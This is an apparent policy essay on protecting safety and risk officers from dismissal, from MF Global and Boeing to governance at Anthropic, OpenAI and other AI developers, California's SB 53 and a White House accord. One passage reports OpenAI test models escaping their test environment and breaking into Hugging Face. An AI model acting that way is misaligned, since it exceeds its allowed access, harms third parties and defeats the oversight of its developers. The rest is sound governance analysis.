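A rule requiring board approval would have made Crosby argue his case to the directors first, but it probably would not have saved Moore, because they later accepted KPMG's conclusions. Telling the regulator was not enough either. It knew of the dispute and did not take Moore's side, and Crosby had been on its board since January 2004. The most important protections would have been an investigation by someone the bank had not chosen and then a right for Moore to publish his own account. Even these might not have prevented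 the collapse, because the worst losses came from loans to companies, while Moore had worked mainly on how the bank sold products to ordinary customers.

Michael Roseman became chief risk officer of the US broker MF Global in 2008. Two years later its new chief executive, Jon Corzine, began borrowing money to buy the bonds of financially weak European governments. Roseman told Congress in 2012 that he had warned Corzine and the board about the risks to the company's cash and capital if markets turned. He said that others at the company dismissed his scenarios as implausible, and that the board raised the limit on the bonds to nearly $5 billion.

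MF Global replaced Roseman in early 2011. His successor reported to the chief operating officer, according to a House subcommittee's investigation. The holdings grew to about $6.3 billion, and lenders and customers lost confidence. The company went bankrupt on 31 October 2011. About $1.6 billion of customers' money was missing, but customers eventually recovered it.

Requiring board approval for Roseman's removal would not have helped him, because the directors had heard his warnings and sided with Corzine. A good-cause rule might have kept him in his job, but he had no power to stop the purchases. A duty to disclose his removal and discuss it with regulators could have helped. Regulators did not make MF Global hold more capital against the bonds until August 2011, months after he left, and with his account they could have asked about the bonds much sooner. The Basel Committee had recommended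 such disclosure and discussion in October 2010, but its advice was for banks, and MF Global was a broker. Nobody has proved that Roseman lost his job because of the warnings, which is another reason to have regulators ask about a removal when it happens.

### The departing auditor's statement

Moore and Roseman told legislators what had happened only after their companies had failed. Auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's financial statements, must by law give their reasons when they leave.

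Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, an auditor who stops auditing a listed company must send it a statement of the reasons, and failing to do so is a crime. The company has 14 days to pass the statement to its shareholders or ask a court to block it. The court can block it only if the auditor is using the statement to get needless publicity for defamatory claims. The auditor also sends a copy to the public register of companies.

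In the United States, a company that changes auditors must report the change within four business days and describe any important disagreements with the former auditor from the past two financial years. It must then ask the former auditor for a letter that says whether the company's account is correct, and it must publish the letter.

Both systems avoid a flaw in the notice-and-reasons rules for public officials, which require a written explanation only from the party that dismissed the official. Because an auditor can contradict a false explanation within days, the company has a reason not to give one.

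The statement can have a large effect. In October 2024 the accounting firm Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro Computer, saying it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". Super Micro's share price fell by about a third on the day it disclosed the resignation. A special committee of its board later reported finding no evidence of misconduct, so such a statement can also hurt a company that may have done nothing wrong.

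Many departing auditors cite only fees or a routine change of firm, because a reputation for embarrassing old clients can make it harder to win new ones. An employee has stronger reasons to stay quiet than an audit firm, which has other income and its own lawyers. Someone leaving a company may need a reference, own shares that would lose value if the statement caused alarm, or have signed a promise not to criticise the employer. A duty to give reasons helps such a person partly by removing the choice to stay quiet, as long as the law also protects them from the consequences.

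### Boeing's certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, delegates much of the work of certifying aircraft to the manufacturers. At Boeing, employees in a special unit check parts of a design against the safety rules and approve them on the FAA's behalf, a power that data protection officers and risk officers lack. Boeing pays these employees, but it needs their approval or the FAA's to get the aircraft certified.

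Before 2009, Boeing's certifiers dealt mostly with FAA engineers. The FAA then let Boeing manage them through its own unit, which gave the company they were checking more of the supervision. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee published results from a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the certifiers who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey cannot show that pressure caused the crashes, but Boeing had this warning two years before the first one.

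Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve each certifier a manufacturer chooses and provide advisers certifiers can talk to. A supervisor at a maker of large passenger aircraft can be fined for interfering with a certifier's work. Interference includes threats, harassment, and assigning duties that conflict with the certifier's work for the FAA. The Act also extended aviation whistleblower protections to manufacturers' employees.

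The Act also set up a panel of outside experts to examine how well such protections worked. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, conducted over 250 interviews and published its report in February 2024, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It concluded that Boeing had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation by reorganising the management of its certifiers, but that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and layoff rankings. It also found that many employees were confused about how to report safety concerns and doubted that their reports would stay confidential.

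Retaliation through pay and layoffs is hard to police because a slightly smaller pay rise leaves no evidence of the manager's motive. A ban on threats does not cover a manager who retaliates without making one. A company can reduce the problem by having people outside the product teams set certifiers' pay, and the regulator can check afterwards whether certifiers who raised objections fell behind their colleagues.

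The power to refuse approval also exposes officers to more pressure than a purely advisory role does. A company can proceed over a data protection officer's objection, so it has less reason to bully the officer. A certifier who refuses can delay an aircraft with billions of dollars in orders, which gives the people who need the signature a strong reason to pressure the certifier.

### Why Article II does not reach company employees

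*Trump v. Slaughter* does not prevent Congress from protecting officers inside companies. The President's removal power under Article II of the Constitution covers officers of the United States, who hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant federal authority. A bank's risk officer works for the bank, so a law forbidding banks to dismiss risk officers without good cause would restrict the banks without limiting the President's power.

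Many federal laws already limit private companies' power to dismiss employees. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, an employee of a listed company who is fired for reporting fraud can win reinstatement and back pay. Constitutional challenges to such rules would need a basis other than Article II. A company might argue that a duty to publish its reasons for a dismissal violates its freedom of speech.

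Boeing's certifiers are more like government officials because they act for the FAA. But the FAA keeps control of that authority, since it may withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate. So a law that stops Boeing from punishing a certifier still leaves the executive branch free to stop relying on that person.

The Supreme Court's limits on removal protection might apply to a company officer whom a federal agency appointed and who could issue binding legal orders to the company. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, the Court applied those limits to a board that oversees company auditors. The board is formally a private nonprofit corporation, but a federal agency appoints its members and it exercises government power. Congress can avoid most of that risk by letting the company appoint the officer and leaving binding orders to the regulator.

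Ordinary employment law is a bigger obstacle in the United States, where most private employers can dismiss staff at will. In Germany, a data protection officer who loses the role usually still has a job with general protection against unfair dismissal. If an American law copied only the rule about the role, the company could still end the person's employment at will.

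## How protected are safety officers inside AI companies?

The main American AI companies can usually dismiss a safety officer for any reason, as they can most of their employees. At Anthropic and OpenAI, certain people can block a model's release, but neither company has published a list of permitted grounds for removing them. Since January 2026, California has banned retaliation against some safety staff. The law gives a dismissed officer a good legal claim, but it doesn't stop the release the officer objected to.

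| Company | Who approves a release | Who can stop it | Who controls the people who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, and the board | Stockholders and an independent trust, which elect the directors |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A safety committee of the nonprofit that controls the company | The nonprofit's board, nearly all of whose members also sit on the company's board |
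| Google DeepMind | Executives on internal councils | Google's management | Google's parent company, Alphabet |
| Meta | Senior executives | Meta's management | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the shareholder votes |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Not clear from its public documents | SpaceX's management | Elon Musk |

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks whose current version took effect on 8 July, requires the company to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer on its staff. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts and receives reports that colleagues have broken the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models. Company experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment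 is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead.

If both of them must agree, the officer has a veto. But the policy does not specify what happens when they disagree, who appoints the officer, how long the officer serves or who can remove them. A chief executive who can replace the officer can get around the veto by appointing someone more willing to agree.

In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is much harder to pressure than an ordinary employee. But he also owns part of the company and helps lead the research he has to judge. EU law does not let a data protection officer hold a second job that involves reviewing their own decisions.

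The officer sits below the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can elect a majority of its directors. The board and the Trust normally receive a risk report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. But they must approve the report themselves if a "major role" in Anthropic's case for going ahead is played by "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. Their approval matters because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic can use these reports to call the industry's risk unacceptably high and still proceed. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument plays a major role. If the chief executive and the officer do, they also decide whether the board and the Trust get a vote.

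The Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. The policy gives it no say over the officer's job, although the directors it elects could help remove a chief executive who dismissed the officer for a bad reason. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent.

The policy gives other staff more protection. They can report violations anonymously, and can go to a board member if the report is about the officer. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. A separate list of Anthropic's commitments describes an emergency alert system and a forum for general concerns. The most useful protection may be that at least 200 employees see each risk report without redactions, so dismissing one person would not hide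 its contents.

The board can rewrite all of this after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. In the first, it dropped a commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be right, but the revisions also show how quickly a company can change the standard its safety officer has to apply.

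### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's arrangement has more legal force, because two state attorneys general required it before they let the company restructure in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which is now a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit has a Safety and Security Committee. It can order safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair cannot be a director of the for-profit company but can attend all its board meetings. When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission,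 not stockholders' interests.

The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) adds ways to enforce these terms. OpenAI must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. It must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. A San Francisco court would hear disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

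None of this protects an individual. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and nothing in the California agreement stops the nonprofit's board from replacing him. Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", but it is unclear whether that includes a new chair. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that has criticised the restructuring, reports that in September 2026 every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. So the directors who run the company could also choose who oversees it. OpenAI had a year to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, but had not done so after ten months.

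The nonprofit has its own financial interest in the success of OpenAI's products. It held about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, at the time of the restructuring, and OpenAI did not answer a reporter's questions about safeguards for the nonprofit's independence (CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)).

Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony weakens the criticism by Robert Weissman of Public Citizen in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

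In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York Times found that executives had ignored staff warnings about security months earlier.

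Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee, which is overseeing the investigation, heard those warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. They can stop a release when someone brings them the evidence, but this incident happened during testing, before any release. The committee therefore depends on employees to pass on bad news, and the agreements with the attorneys general do not protect those employees.

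OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group judges how dangerous a model is and whether the safeguards are good enough, then advises the leadership. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and EU law. Not For Private Gain points out that this document leaves out the group's responsibility for those judgments. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, so the group's role now appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which is harder to enforce.

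### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

The other three companies disclose much less. Under its safety framework, Google DeepMind refers serious risks to internal councils. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads one on advanced AI, and two executives lead another on responsibility and safety. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure.

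Under Meta's February 2025 framework, senior leaders decide what to do about a risky model after internal teams review it. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who disagree with him, so a board committee at Meta could do less to protect a safety officer than one at a company with no controlling shareholder.

SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI promised to make particular employees responsible for particular risks, and said that staff could report concerns about imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. The framework gave the employees responsible for risks no job security. Executives at any of these companies may have private contracts that promise notice or severance pay, but severance pay would not keep an officer in post.

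### The internal teams in the White House accord

All five of these companies signed the accord with Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, along with the chip maker Nvidia. It asks for four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
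2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the other three.

The second layer is the closest thing to a national standard for safety officers inside AI companies. The companies promised to "empower an internal team", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Published accounts of the accord don't specify the team's powers, who appoints its leader or when the company may dismiss that leader. A company could keep its promise while making the team report to the head of product and dismissing its leader over disagreements.

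The fourth layer is more promising, because a team that reports to independent directors can bypass the chief executive. But the accord does not explicitly allow the team to meet the committee without management in the room, and it gives the committee no vote on the team leader's job. Bank supervisors have recommended such a vote for chief risk officers since 2010.

The companies have since agreed to form the teams by 31 December. The date for both internal standards and board reviews is 31 January 2027, but each company has agreed only that it "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Duball reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

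### Risk responsibilities in the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about who should do what. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can more easily show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the relevant measures, and Meta refused to sign.

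A developer that signed must divide responsibility for severe risks into four jobs: overseeing how the company handles them, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. The independent checkers report to the board or another suitable independent body. The company must give people in all four jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. Evaluators need computing power to test models, and a company can quietly weaken a safety team by giving that computing power to someone else.

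Companies that follow the code should also have a healthy "risk culture". The code's signs of one include staff with enough independence to assess risks without bias, and no retaliation against workers who give the authorities information about severe risks. Its examples of retaliation include demotion and bad performance reviews as well as dismissal. But these are only indicators that a company may point to, and a dismissed employee could not enforce them in court. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, which gives workers in the EU a firmer right, but most of the people who decide on releases at these companies work in California or London.

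### Whistleblower protection in California

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly covers a safety officer inside the company, but not a contractor or an engineer on another team who happens to find a problem. However, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law.

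The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken SB 53.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make. An officer who only believes that testing was rushed may not meet that standard. A breach of SB 53 is often easier to show, because large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company skipped a test it had committed to in its framework, the officer can report a violation without having to show a catastrophic risk.

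The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not leaks to journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If they show that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can also order the company to take the employee back while the case continues. To get this order, the employee needs only to show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would frighten colleagues into silence. The US inspectors general who could not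 show irreparable harm in 2025 might well have won a temporary order under this test.

The motive for a dismissal will still be hard to establish. In April 2024, before SB 53 existed, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on one of its safety teams. He says he had angered managers by sending board members a memo about weak security, and that the stated reason for firing him, sharing a document with outside researchers, was a pretext. OpenAI said he had leaked information and that his security concerns had nothing to do with the dismissal. Under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to prove its version in court if he counted as a covered employee and the memo as a protected report, but neither is certain.

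The law may change soon. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to add rules to it. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in 2025 that would protect AI whistleblowers, including contractors.

### When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do so. The nonprofit controlled the business, investors had no seats on the board, and most of the directors owned no shares.

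Altman was back within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them all jobs. Many also had money at stake, since OpenAI was about to let staff sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter too. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted for the dismissal, left the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

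Accounts differ on the role safety concerns played in the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Helen Toner, a member of the old board, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

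Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that OpenAI has clearly operated as a for-profit business since at least November 2023, whatever its formal structure. That slightly overstates the case, because the safety committee set up in 2024 has delayed models. But the November 2023 crisis did show that a board's legal power does little if staff can leave together and a rich investor is ready to hire them. The old directors made this worse by barely explaining themselves, which left staff and investors with no evidence to weigh against a popular chief executive. If Kolter's committee ever blocks a major release over the company's objections, it will face the same groups with even more money at stake, and it will need evidence it can show them.

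### When the team disappears

OpenAI has also reorganised or closed several safety teams without needing to dismiss anyone for objecting. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would work on controlling future AI systems. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The company said spreading the work across its research groups would help it meet its safety goals. Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power.

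In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who led its work on catastrophic risks, to a research project on reasoning. Altman called the new project very important. In October 2024, OpenAI closed the team that advised on its readiness for very advanced AI when its leader, Miles Brundage, left to work independently. In February 2026, it broke up a small team that promoted the company's mission and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

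Each explanation is plausible. Young companies often reorganise, and safety work can do more good inside a product team than in a separate group that the engineers ignore. But a ban on dismissing safety officers without cause would not have applied to any of these changes. A company can promote or move the officer, or merge the team, and the person left in charge of the work may have less standing to object.

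### An objection ten days before a release

Suppose a developer in California plans to release a model on Thursday 18 March 2027. On Monday 8 March, its safety officer tells the chief executive in writing that the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks fail too often, and that the company has skipped a test it had promised in its published framework. The chief executive dismisses the officer on Tuesday 9 March. The officer earns $360,000 a year and has $900,000 in unvested shares. The dates and sums are illustrative. The last three rules in the table are too, because no US law imposes them on AI companies.

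| Rule | What happens to the officer | What happens to the release |
|---|---|---|
| At-will employment | Leaves on 9 March | Goes ahead on 18 March, and outsiders may never hear of the objection |
| Ban on retaliation, as in SB 53 | Leaves on 9 March, but may win back the job or receive money | Goes ahead on 18 March |
| 30 days' notice with reasons | Stays until 8 April | Goes ahead on 18 March unless it needs the officer's approval |
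| Removal only by the board | Stays until the directors vote | The directors can stop it, and now know about the objection |
| Mandatory report to a regulator within a day | Leaves on 9 March | The regulator learns of the objection by 9 March and has nine days to act, if it has the power |

A safety officer dismissed from at-will employment loses any shares not yet earned as well as the salary, and may be offered severance pay in return for silence. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose even shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. It dropped the policy after press reports, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

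The officer has a strong case under SB 53 because skipping the test violated the law and the company fired the officer a day after the report. A judge might order the company to reinstate the officer within a week or two. If the judge refuses and the case takes 18 months, the officer could claim $540,000 in lost pay, minus anything earned elsewhere, probably by also suing under the general whistleblower law. The attorney general could separately seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the skipped test. None of these orders would delay the release, and a company that expects to earn $50 million from the model in its first month might be willing to pay the total.

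The notice rule keeps the officer in the job for 21 days after the release. That helps if the company needs the officer's signature, because it would have to persuade the officer, wait until 8 April or openly break its own rules. If the officer only gives advice, the rule does little more than give the officer time to talk to the board. The rule would also need to ban forced leave. Otherwise the company could take away the officer's laptop on 9 March and pay the salary until the notice ran out.

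If only the board can remove a safety officer, the chief executive has to explain the dismissal to people who can also postpone the launch. The directors could meet by video on 10 March, hear both sides and still have a week to order the missing test. They could also side with the chief executive within half an hour. MF Global's directors sided with their chief executive over the risk officer's warnings. The result depends on who the directors are, and at Meta or SpaceX one man largely chooses them.

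Only the rule on reporting to a regulator would get the objection out of the company before 18 March without anyone's permission. A regulator that can order a pause might ask for the missing test and hold the model for two weeks. One without that power could still interview the officer and ask the company difficult questions, which may be enough to worry its lawyers. Too many reports about minor disagreements would make the rule useless, so it would have to apply only to formal written objections from a designated officer.

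California has no such duty. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but an objection to an unreleased model is not an incident. The EU code requires a developer to send the AI Office a report on a new model's risks, normally by the day of release, explaining why the developer considers them acceptable. The code does not specifically require the developer to mention that its safety officer disagreed.
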